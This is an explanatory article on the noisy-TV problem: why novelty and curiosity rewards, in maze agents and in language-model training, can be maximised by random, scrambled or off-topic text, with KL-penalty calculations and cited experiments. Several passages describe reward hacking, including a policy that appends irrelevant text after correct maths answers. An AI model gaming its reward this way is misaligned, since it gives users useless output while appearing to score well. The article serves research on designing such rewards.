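# The Noisy-TV Problem for Novelty Rewards on Generated Text

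## Novelty rewards and the noisy-TV problem in curiosity-driven agents

The noisy-TV problem is a failure of learning systems that earn reward for encountering something new. If such a system is near a source of randomness, such as a television that shows a random picture at each press of a button, it can collect reward there forever, because every picture is new and none helps it predict the next. Researchers described the failure in the early 1990s for simulated agents that explore their surroundings. It now applies to language models too, because some researchers train them with a novelty reward, which grows with how much an output differs from a set of comparison outputs or from what a model expects. Random text differs from nearly everything, so it can earn this reward even though it is useless to a reader.

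### Tokens, policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where the next word is likely to be "blue", "green" or "clear" and unlikely to be "refrigerator".

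The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/256 has a surprisal of 8 bits. Perplexity converts the average surprisal per token into a number of choices. A text that averages 8 bits per token has a perplexity of 2⁸ = 256, as if every token were drawn from 256 equally likely options. High perplexity means that the model assigns the text low probability. Entropy is the surprisal expected before an outcome is known, averaged over all possible outcomes and weighted by their probabilities. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

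Other measures compare texts with each other. One measures repetition by counting the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that texts share. Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the distance between two embeddings can indicate how much the texts differ in meaning, regardless of wording.

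In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. The policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. Most of the reward arrives at the end of the response. In mathematics training, it is often an outcome reward, which is based only on the final answer. For open-ended requests, it usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's preferences to score the quality of a whole response.

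### Why trained models repeat themselves

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers then post-train it, typically in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Post-training makes the model more helpful and more accurate, but the model also tends to give much the same answer each time.

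In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 openly available models write more than 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet even the model that rhymed the fewest different words rhymed 3,794 of them across the collection. The models could write varied verse, but they gave most of that variety a low probability.

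Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing stage by stage in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released the intermediate checkpoints. They drew 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and estimated from the embeddings how many distinct answers each set amounted to. The estimate was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure fell to 1.3.

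In the Olmo family, earlier training stages reduced diversity more than reinforcement learning did. In the version that reasons at length before answering, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, and reinforcement learning restored 4 percentage points. In the version that answers directly, fine-tuning removed 38%, preference optimisation another 23 points and reinforcement learning another 5. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93%. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the direct version. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity of both style and meaning declined steadily during reinforcement learning as the policy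 concentrated its probability on high-reward responses.

Some of this narrowing is not a loss, because a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. To separate this effect from the rest of the narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurement on correct responses only. On a test of instruction-following, 83% of the narrowing remained among the correct responses, compared with 38% on a set of short programming problems. They also found that responses can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. On story prompts, a measure of n-gram variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A novelty reward based on n-grams could therefore push training in a different direction from one based on embeddings.

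Restoring variety would have practical benefits. Drawing many answers and keeping the best one helps only if the answers differ. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds that automated research agents benefit from exploring more broadly, and that uniform model output makes the writing people produce with its help less creative. Reinforcement learning also needs variety, because many current methods sample several responses to a prompt and reinforce the better ones, and near-duplicates leave little to compare. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) addresses this concern by making diversity part of the reward.

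### The reward with a novelty term

Most such methods are variations on one objective. For a prompt x and a response y, training maximises the average of

R(x, y) + η N(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

R is the quality reward, N is the novelty reward, and η sets how much novelty counts. The last term is the KL penalty, where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that usually dates from before reinforcement learning. The logarithm of their ratio, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) defines it in this standard form. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and β sets how strongly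 it is penalized.

Sun and colleagues train on a sum of this kind, with a novelty reward for individual tokens. They had Google's Gemma-2B write ten summaries of each Reddit post and measured the share of distinct n-grams across the ten. The share was 0.40 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.21 after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 0.28 when the novelty term was added. The reward model's score did not fall with the novelty term (0.95 against 0.90 without it). The larger Gemma-7B gained much less distinctness, from 0.118 to 0.136.

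The KL penalty preserves some diversity by itself. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that output diversity keeps declining without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy. But the penalty only keeps the policy close to what the reference model already tends to write, and does not reward good ideas that the reference model seldom produces. Some training recipes, including the one for Olmo 3's reasoning version, omit it.

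How strongly the penalty holds back useless text depends on the size of β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises the objective when the only reward is R: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If N is a fixed score for each response, the same derivation holds with R + ηN in place of R. (When N compares a response with the policy's own current output, the scores shift as the policy changes, and the formula describes only a snapshot.)

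If an ordinary answer has quality 1 and novelty 0, a scrambled answer has quality 0 and novelty 2, and η is 1, then the scrambled answer's total reward is one point higher. Suppose the reference model makes the scrambled answer a million times less probable than the ordinary one. With β = 0.1, the one-point lead multiplies its relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the policy still makes it 45 times less probable. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the policy then makes the scrambled answer 485 times more probable than the ordinary one.

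### Curiosity as prediction error

Novelty rewards are older than language models. They come from research on exploration, which is difficult because useful rewards can be very rare. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, the learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce until the agent happens to find the exit. Curiosity rewards give it something to reinforce before then by rewarding the agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict.

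The most common version works with a predictor, a model that learns alongside the agent to guess what the agent will observe next. At each step the agent makes an observation and chooses an action, the predictor assigns probabilities to the possible next observations, and the agent then receives

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

The reward is the surprisal of what actually happened, as Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. The predictor then trains on the new observation. If the agent returns to the same place, the predictor guesses better and the reward shrinks, so the agent does best by moving on to something unfamiliar.

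This works well in many environments. Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone, with no access to the score, in 54 environments that included 48 Atari games. The better of two agent designs outscored random play in about three quarters of the Atari games. An agent playing Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which the predictor could already predict well.

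These games are largely predictable, which is why the reward fades as it should. To see what happens otherwise, write p for the true probabilities of the next observation and q for the predictor's. The expected reward is

−Σ p log q = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the sum runs over all possible next observations. KL(p ‖ q) is the divergence between the truth and the prediction, the same measure as in the KL penalty. It is the part that learning can remove, and for a perfect predictor it is zero. H(p) is the entropy of the transition, and no amount of learning changes it. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, draw the conclusion that even with infinite experience the reward converges to this entropy and not to zero.

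For example, an agent might stand in a corridor next to a television with 256 equally likely channels. Before training, its predictor assigns equal probability to 1,024 views, whatever the agent does, so a step along the corridor and a press of the remote control each give log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of reward. The predictor then learns that the corridor always looks the same, and the reward for walking there falls to zero. It also learns that the television shows only 256 of the views, each equally often, so the reward for pressing falls only to 8 bits, the entropy of the channel. The agent receives those 8 bits at every press for as long as it keeps pressing. If the exit of the maze is worth 1 point and each bit of curiosity reward is worth 0.01, 13 presses give 1.04 points, more than the exit.

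Practical systems often use the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation instead of a logarithm. The same thing happens there, with variance in place of entropy, because the best prediction for a random picture is the average picture, and every actual picture differs from it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits and no agent. Their predictor was given a digit and had to predict the next image, which was identical after a 0 and a random digit from 2 to 9 after a 1. A predictor that minimised squared error learned the first kind of transition but never the second, so a curiosity reward based on its errors would have stayed much higher for the random digits.

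An agent that keeps watching a noisy television is optimising its reward correctly, and a better learning algorithm would arrive at this behaviour sooner. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that the prediction error is highest in front of the television and never decreases there, so watching it maximises total reward.

### Where the problem was first described

The idea and its flaw appeared within about a year of each other. Jürgen Schmidhuber set out the original scheme in work from 1990 and 1991, including *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). A controller earns reinforcement whenever its world model, the predictor described above, makes a wrong prediction. As the world model improves, the reinforcement fades and the controller becomes "bored" with the situation.

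Schmidhuber (1991) raised the objection in a second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. In a nondeterministic environment, the controller will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable and keep receiving reinforcement for it, even though the world model cannot be expected to improve there. The paper proposed rewarding improvement in the predictor's reliability instead of rewarding its errors, an approach that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and other recent work still develop. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) conceded that the first version had "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

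That assumption fails because prediction error has several causes. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples. The outcome may be random. The predictor may lack necessary information or be too simple for the task. Finally, training may not have found the best solution available to the predictor. Only a shortage of examples is a good reason to revisit a situation, but the agent cannot tell the cause from the error alone, because the error is a single number.

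Uncertainty is epistemic if more experience would remove it and aleatoric if it lies in the process itself. Jarrett and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a bet on a die. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but already understands the game and would learn nothing about it from another bet. A reward for prediction error would still encourage that person to keep betting.

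### The television in the maze

By 2018 the noisy television was a familiar thought experiment, and Burda and colleagues decided to test it. They had not seen the problem in their games, so they built a simulated three-dimensional maze of nine rooms that would produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. The environment gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward.

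They first ran the maze without a television. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it in any trial. Agents that also received a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Agents therefore needed the curiosity reward in this maze, so a fault in that reward would be easy to see.

The agents saw images, and predicting images pixel by pixel works badly, since small irrelevant details can dominate the error. Burda and colleagues therefore converted each image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and had the predictor guess the next features. They tried two ways of producing them:

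- **Random features** come from a neural network whose random initial settings never change. The network compresses the image without any notion of what matters in it.
- **Inverse dynamics features** come from a network that learns to tell, from the images before and after a step, which action the agent took. To do this it must represent the things the agent can affect, and it has no need to represent anything else.

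Inverse dynamics features should give some protection against a noisy television. Static that flickers regardless of what the agent does contains no information about the agent's actions, so the network can learn to ignore it. Burda and colleagues, however, gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. A change of channel now showed that the agent had taken that action, so representing the screen helped the network predict actions. Mavor-Parker and colleagues compare this to giving the agent a remote control, and they take the experiment as proof that inverse dynamics features are vulnerable to noise that the agent can trigger.

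With the television in place, learning slowed drastically for both kinds of features. When Burda and colleagues ran the experiment for long enough, however, the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently. One possible explanation, which the paper did not test, is that an agent whose actions are still partly random occasionally finds the goal by chance, and the reward there makes it more likely to return.

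The experiment is modest evidence. It covers one maze with one television, in an environment the researchers built to show the effect, and they reported the slowdown as learning curves rather than a failure rate. It shows that the television can trap a working agent, and that the agent can escape when another reward favors leaving.

Later experiments produced more complete failures. Mavor-Parker and colleagues put an action-controlled television into simple grid worlds of four and six rooms. Agents with an ordinary prediction-error reward explored well without the television but hardly explored when it was present. Agents that subtracted an estimate of the noise from their reward still explored with the television there.

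*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the damage to the predictor itself. Its environment is a 30-by-30 grid. The cells in one half are learnable, while each visit to a cell in the other half produces 200 fresh random binary digits. A predictor's best guess for each digit is 0.5, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary. After 35,000 steps with Schmidhuber's original curiosity reward, the predictor's average error on the learnable half was 7.11, about the same as the lowest error achievable on the random half.

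### Noise that comes from the predictor or the agent

Burda and colleagues made two further remarks, both of which apply to text at least as well as to mazes.

The noisy-TV problem can arise without true randomness. A poor learning algorithm, a predictor that is too simple or an incomplete view of the environment can also cause it. Suppose a television runs through a fixed but thoroughly scrambled list of a million pictures. A predictor with enough memory would eventually learn the list, and the reward would fall to zero. To a small predictor that cannot store the list, the pictures stay as surprising as random ones, so the agent has the same incentive to keep watching. Similarly, the order of a shuffled deck of cards is fixed, but an agent that sees only the backs cannot predict the next card. In his history, Schmidhuber makes the same point about predictors with limited computing power.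 Whether something counts as noise for a curiosity reward therefore depends partly on the predictor. A stronger predictor can remove some of the traps, but never those that come from true randomness.

If an agent is a source of randomness in its environment, it can reward itself without making any progress. The television in the maze came close to this, since the agent controlled when the picture changed but not what came next. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish this kind of noise, which appears when the agent takes a particular action, from noise confined to a particular place and noise present everywhere. An agent can leave a noisy place, but noise it produces by its own action may be available at every step.

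A language model writing a response is in that position, because the text changes only through the tokens the model samples. If the reward grows with the surprisal of the text, the model can raise it without any outside source of noise by giving more probability to unlikely tokens.

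## Why random text scores high on measures of novelty

### A deterministic environment and a random policy

When a language model writes a response, each new state is the previous text plus the chosen token. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the environment deterministic. The same text plus the same token always gives the same next text, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In the maze, the agent pressed a button and the television supplied the picture, but a language model fills both roles, because the probabilities it gives to tokens determine how random the text is.

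The curiosity reward from the maze, the surprisal of the next observation, would fall to zero if applied unchanged to generated text. The current text and the chosen token together determine the next text, so a perfect predictor would always assign it a surprisal of zero.

Most novelty rewards for text either use the surprisal of each chosen token, −log q(token | text so far), where q is a language model, or compare the finished response with other responses. Both measure the novelty of the policy's own choices. If q is the policy, the average surprisal per token is the policy's entropy. A policy that maximises this entropy gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, so it writes random text.

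A model writes its own responses, but an agent that runs programs or reads web pages also receives text from outside, and some of that text may be random. A page that shows a new random string each time it loads would be a noisy TV in the original sense.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a user asks how to keep a houseplant alive during a two-week holiday, and the policy might write any of three responses, each 20 tokens long:

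- **A useful answer:** "Water it well, move it out of direct sun and stand the pot on a tray of gravel."
- **A random string:** 20 tokens, each picked with equal probability from a vocabulary of 50,000.
- **An off-topic sentence:** a fluent statement about the treaties that ended the Thirty Years' War.

If the useful answer has a perplexity of 10, its surprisal is 20 × ln 10, or about 46 nats. (A nat is the unit of surprisal for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.) The random string has a surprisal of 20 × ln 50,000, or about 216 nats, under a model that assigns every token equal probability. Any other model gives random strings a higher average surprisal, because in the formula H(p) + KL(p ‖ q) from the previous section, the entropy stays at 216 nats and the divergence adds to it. This includes language models trained on English, and better training on English will not bring their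 average below 216 nats.

A fluent policy is very unlikely to produce the random string at first, but training can lead it there gradually. Surprisal is summed over tokens, so replacing one ordinary word in the useful answer with a one-in-a-million token raises that position's contribution from 2.3 nats to 13.8, and the total from 46 to about 58. Training then reinforces the unlikely choice, and the next unlikely token raises the score again.

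### N-gram overlap

An n-gram measure computes the share of a response's n-grams that do not occur in a set of comparison texts. These texts may be the policy's earlier outputs, other responses to the same prompt or a training corpus.

A 20-token response contains 17 overlapping 4-grams. An archive of a million earlier responses of that length holds at most 17 million distinct 4-grams, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸. The chance that the random string shares a 4-gram with the archive is about one in 20 billion, so it gets practically the highest possible score. The useful answer probably scores lower, because phrases such as "out of direct sun" appear in many answers about houseplants.

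Random text stays novel even after the policy has written a great deal of it, because there are so many possible strings. With a small television, repetition does reduce the reward. Suppose the reward for a picture is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has seen it. With 256 channels, the agent will have seen each picture about 100 times after 25,600 presses, and the reward will have fallen to a tenth of its original value. But there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of only ten tokens. A policy that had written a trillion of them would have covered one part in 10³⁵, so its next random string would almost certainly be new. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) describes rewards based on counts as simple but unsuited to large decision spaces.

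An archive can even make the problem worse. There are only so many sensible ways to look after a houseplant, so good answers become familiar and their novelty reward falls, while the reward for noise stays the same.

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) measured how such scores respond to damaged text. They had OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo write sets of four sentences that all had to contain the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They made some sets more repetitive by adding paraphrases and damaged others by shuffling words. They also asked the model for grammatical sentences that made no sense. The table gives average scores on two n-gram measures and two embedding measures. Higher scores mean more diversity.

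| Set of sentences | Share of distinct 4-grams | Lack of n-gram overlap between sentences | Average embedding distance | Embedding distance to nearest sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.0 | 87.6 | 26.8 | 20.1 |
| One sentence, two paraphrases of it and one other | 89.9 | 71.9 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| Nouns and pronouns shuffled | 98.1 | 95.2 | 28.8 | 22.5 |
| All words shuffled | 99.9 | 99.1 | 27.6 | 21.3 |
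| Grammatical nonsense | 90.3 | 89.8 | 42.0 | 35.2 |

Shuffling all the words brought both n-gram scores close to 100, although it added no ideas and no new words. Zhang and colleagues also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which of two sets was more diverse, and told it not to count nonsense as diversity. On the original and paraphrased sets, an n-gram overlap measure agreed with GPT-4o in 73.5% of comparisons. On the shuffled and nonsensical sets, it agreed in only 27.6%, well below the 50% expected by chance. Human judges agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's ratings (80.6%), but this was checked only on sets that weren't shuffled or nonsensical.

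N-gram measures also overrate ordinary rewording. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that as a passage gets longer, its exact overlap with a source falls to zero, even if it is a close paraphrase. Human readers seldom find an expression creative just because its wording is new. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty were not considered creative by expert writers.

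### Embedding distance

An embedding measure returns a distance between the embeddings of two texts, usually the cosine distance, which is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Papers turn these distances into a score in several ways. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) averages the distance over all pairs in a set. *Forty Shades of Blue* trains a model with a reward based on the distance from a response to the closest alternative response. Davydov and colleagues use the distance from a text to the closest document in the model's training corpus.

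Embedding measures handle paraphrase much better than n-gram measures do. In the table, the paraphrased sets have clearly lower embedding scores than the originals. Shuffling the words raises the average distance only from 26.8 to 27.6. This does not show that embeddings resist noise in general, because a shuffled sentence keeps all its original words and so stays connected to its subject, while the random string in the houseplant example has no such connection.

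How far a random string lies from ordinary text depends on the embedding model. *Benchmarking LLM powered Chatbots* (2023) compared reference answers with random words and found a cosine similarity of about 0 with a model from the Sentence Transformers family and about 0.5 with Universal Sentence Encoder. Random words would therefore have a cosine distance of about 1 under the first model and about 0.5 under the second.

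Different pieces of gibberish can also lie close to each other in embedding space. In *Signal in Noise*, Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues (2022) used CharacterBERT, a model that reads words letter by letter, to embed 40,000 common English words, 40,000 random letter strings and 20,000 invented but pronounceable words. The random strings occupied a separate region, which had less internal structure than the region of real words. A linear classifier separated real words from random strings with 98.9% accuracy. On an axis from 0 to 1 fitted to the data, random strings had a median position of 0.17, invented words 0.50 and real words 0.75.

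These were single words, and the evidence on longer strings is mostly informal. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Some questions about text-embedding-ada-002's embedding*, a user who expected junk strings to be far apart found that most of them were close together and away from sensible sentences. Another user then found a pair of odd strings with a similarity of only 0.49, which is low for that model, so the pattern has exceptions.

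*Sticking to the Mean* (2025) found a related effect with pairs of Wikipedia sentences. Repeatedly adding certain unusual tokens to one sentence pulled the pair's similarity towards the middle of its normal range. Such a token would make two near-identical answers look less similar, but two very different texts look more similar.

If random strings cluster together, the reward for each one depends on how many of the responses are random. Suppose that two useful houseplant answers are 0.2 apart, two random strings are 0.3 apart, and a random string is 0.9 from any useful answer. The policy writes eight responses, and each earns its average distance to the other seven. A single random string among seven useful answers earns 0.9, while each useful answer earns 0.3. If all eight responses are random strings, each earns only 0.3. Under these assumptions, the measure pushes the policy towards random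 strings at first, but their advantage shrinks as they become more common. The advantage would not shrink if each response were compared with a fixed collection of human writing instead.

Fluent text on unrelated subjects has no such limit. Eight sentences on subjects such as the Thirty Years' War, volcanoes and bookkeeping could all be about 0.9 apart, and none would help with the houseplant. The grammatical nonsense in the table comes closest to this case. It had by far the highest embedding scores, 42.0 against 26.8 for the originals, even though every sentence contained the required words. Its share of distinct 4-grams was lower than that of the originals. A policy could therefore exploit an n-gram reward by scrambling words, and an embedding reward by writing fluent sentences that make no sense or leave the subject.

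Real words chosen at random also score high. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) examines a creativity test that asks for ten nouns as unrelated as possible and scores the average embedding distance between the first seven valid ones. The paper compares language models with a program that picks nouns at random from WordNet, a lexical database. No model family beat the program at any sampling temperature tried.

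### Surprisal under a model

A surprisal measure uses a language model to compute a response's total or average surprisal, or its perplexity. It takes little compute because it needs no archive or second text. *CDE* (2025), a training method for reasoning models, uses the perplexity of the policy's own response as a curiosity bonus. The paper warns that without limits the policy may learn to write improbable, low-quality text.

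Random tokens have their largest advantage over useful text on this kind of measure, averaging at least 216 nats in the example against 46 for the useful text. Yang and colleagues write that methods of this type reward surprising word choice as if it were meaningful exploration, so a model can inflate its score with incoherent output. The off-topic sentence gains much less. Its first few words are unexpected after a question about houseplants, but a language model soon adjusts to the new subject and predicts the rest about as well as it would any other sentence.

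A few very unlikely tokens can distort the score. A single token with a probability of one in a billion contributes 20.7 nats, as much as nine tokens of ordinary fluent text. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which also rewards improbable tokens, adds a penalty to keep a few of them from dominating the reward.

The best strategy for maximizing surprisal also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A policy that scores its own text does best by picking tokens uniformly at random. If a frozen model does the scoring, the policy does best by choosing the token with the lowest probability under that model at each step, which involves no randomness. If each of those tokens had a probability of one in a trillion, 20 of them would have a surprisal of about 553 nats, and the policy could earn this reward by producing the same useless string every time. An n-gram or embedding measure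 that compared the responses with each other would detect the repetition, but surprisal under a frozen model would not.

One participant in a forum discussion, *ideas for benchmarking llm creativity*, reports that passages to which language models assign low probability bear little resemblance to what a reader would call interesting or surprising. This impression is weak evidence, but the formula for surprisal gives no reason to expect otherwise, because it has no term for whether a text means anything.

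### Prediction error of a learned network

The fourth kind of measure is closest to the curiosity rewards in the maze. A small network trains on the policy's earlier responses, and its error on a new response is the novelty score. In random network distillation, a common version, a second network with random, fixed weights turns each response into a list of numbers. The small network learns to reproduce that list, but is accurate only for responses similar to those it has trained on. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists this technique among current exploration methods for language models, along with novelty scores computed from embeddings and from a model's internal activations.

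The second network is fixed, so the same text always produces the same list. The small network can therefore learn the list for any particular string, including a random one, and the reward for repeating that string falls to zero. But a policy that writes random text does not repeat itself, so its reward fades only if the small network can generalise from old gibberish to new. If the fixed network gives all gibberish similar lists, as CharacterBERT grouped random letter strings, the small network should learn this quickly and the reward should shrink. If every random string has a very different list, the reward should stay high.

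No direct measurement seems to show which of these happens in practice. Yang and colleagues consider it an open question whether prediction errors capture meaningful novelty across whole chains of reasoning, and note that nobody has compared curiosity methods for language models on a shared benchmark.

A different design gives noise less of an advantage. In *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026), a small network learns to predict the internal representation that the language model computes in its deep layers. The method turns both the real and the predicted representation into token probabilities, and scores each possible next token by

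log π_ref(token | text so far) − log q(token | text so far)

where π_ref comes from the real representation and q from the predicted one. A token scores high if the full model considers it much more likely than the small network does. Being improbable is not enough, because a nonsensical token may be improbable under both. The method also uses the score to adjust the model's own probabilities while it generates text, so a token that the model considers very unlikely usually stays unlikely.

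### Noisy television or ordinary reward hacking

Reward hacking is any behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *CDE* and *Forty Shades of Blue* use the term for useless text that earns a novelty reward. So does *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), which reports a policy that answered mathematics problems correctly and then added random or irrelevant text. A participant in the forum discussion about creativity instead calls the high surprisal of purely random text "the noisy TV problem".

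One reason to prefer the broader term is that nothing in the environment is random, as Yang and colleagues' description of text generation shows. Some of the useless text is not random either. The sentence about the Thirty Years' War is orderly, and the string of least likely tokens under a frozen model is the same every time. N-gram and embedding measures also often involve no predictor, so there may be no prediction error that stays high.

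*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper whose authors include Schmidhuber, argues that a reward for the perplexity of a model's own output should not be called "curiosity". The paper requires a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions that should improve them further, and keep what it has learned. It argues that perplexity rewards, with *CDE* as an example, fail the first condition because a system can be uncertain about its own outputs in ways that have nothing to do with what it knows about the world. This argument is about definitions, but it fits the calculation at the start of this section. A reward for failing to predict the environment would vanish for plain text, and noise can earn a reward again because the measure scores the model's own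 choices instead.

Burda and colleagues' account of the noisy-TV problem already covered agents that produce their own randomness, which supports using that narrower term here instead of "reward hacking". The pattern of reward is also the same. Many kinds of reward hacking exploit errors in a reward model that more or better training data can correct, but more data does not remove the surprisal of random tokens. Even a model with the exact distribution that generated the random string would assign it a surprisal of 216 nats, just as a perfect predictor in the maze still received the television's entropy as reward.

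The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent that watches a noisy television is also earning reward in an unintended way, but they suggest different guards. If the problem is treated as a noisy television, the natural remedy is Schmidhuber's, which rewards improvement in prediction. Random tokens then earn nothing because, as *Beyond Noisy-TVs* explains, observing something unlearnable produces no learning progress. The fixed string of unlikely tokens would also stop earning reward once the model had learned it. But the history of the Thirty Years' War is learnable, so this remedy could still reward the policy for writing about it in answer to a question about houseplants.

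If the problem is that the reward leaves out usefulness, the remedy is to check separately whether a response is coherent, relevant and good. Such checks can catch off-topic sentences as well as random strings, if they cover the whole response. Checking only the final answer would miss text added after it.

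## Rare tokens, and limits on how improbable text may be

The simplest novelty reward for text is the surprisal of a response, which is the negative log of its probability under the reference model. Most training recipes already include a KL penalty, which counteracts this reward. Both terms depend on that probability, so a short calculation shows when the reward outweighs the penalty.

### When the bonus cancels the penalty

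Take the objective from the first section and set the novelty reward N to −log π_ref(y). For a given prompt, training then maximises the average of

R(y) − η log π_ref(y) − β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Collecting the two terms that contain π_ref gives

R(y) + (β − η) log π_ref(y) − β log π(y)

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − η/β) × exp(R(y)/β)

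where ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. With η = 0, this is the formula from the first section.

The exponent 1 − η/β determines how strongly the reference model's probabilities affect the policy's. Suppose two responses have the same quality, but one is a million times less probable under the reference model. If η is half of β, the exponent is ½, and that response is only a thousand times less probable under the policy. If η equals β, the exponent is zero, and the policy's probabilities depend only on quality. If η is larger than β, the exponent is negative, and among equally good responses, those least probable under the reference model become the most probable under the policy. At η = 2β, the response that was a million times less probable becomes a million times more probable.

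Meaningless strings can become more probable overall than sensible ones well before η reaches β, because there are so many more of them. In the houseplant example, a useful 20-token answer had a surprisal of 46 nats. Suppose there are e⁴⁶ such answers (about 10²⁰), each scoring one point higher in quality than a random string. Suppose also that each of the e²¹⁶ random strings (about 10⁹⁴) has a surprisal of 300 nats under the reference model. With β = 0.1 and η = 0.3β, the useful answers together are about 54 million times more probable than all the random strings together. At η = 0.4β, the random strings are about 2,000 times more probable. At η = β, the useful answers would need a quality lead of more than 17 points to be more probable than the random strings.

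These figures describe the best possible policy, and a training run may stop long before reaching it. They also assume that the bonus and the penalty are both sums over all tokens. If the bonus is an average per token, its weight per nat is η divided by the length of the response. With η = 0.1 and a response of 1,000 tokens, that weight is only 0.0001, so values of η from different papers may not be comparable.

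### A bonus with an upper limit

The KL penalty works much better against a novelty score that has a maximum, such as an embedding distance or a capped surprisal. The outcome then depends on β, as with the scrambled answer in the first section. Suppose the reference model gives gibberish a total probability of about one in a million, and gibberish gains at most 0.5 in weighted novelty over ordinary text of equal quality. The odds of gibberish can then rise to about 0.02 with β = 0.05, and to about 72,000 to 1 with β = 0.02.

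A quality reward can reverse this. If gibberish loses 0.4 in quality, its net advantage is only 0.1, and even with β = 0.02 its odds are about 0.00015. In general, gibberish that starts at one in a million becomes more probable than ordinary text when its net advantage exceeds 13.8β. The number of possible meaningless strings no longer matters, because one in a million is their combined probability and the bonus can raise each string's probability by at most the same factor.

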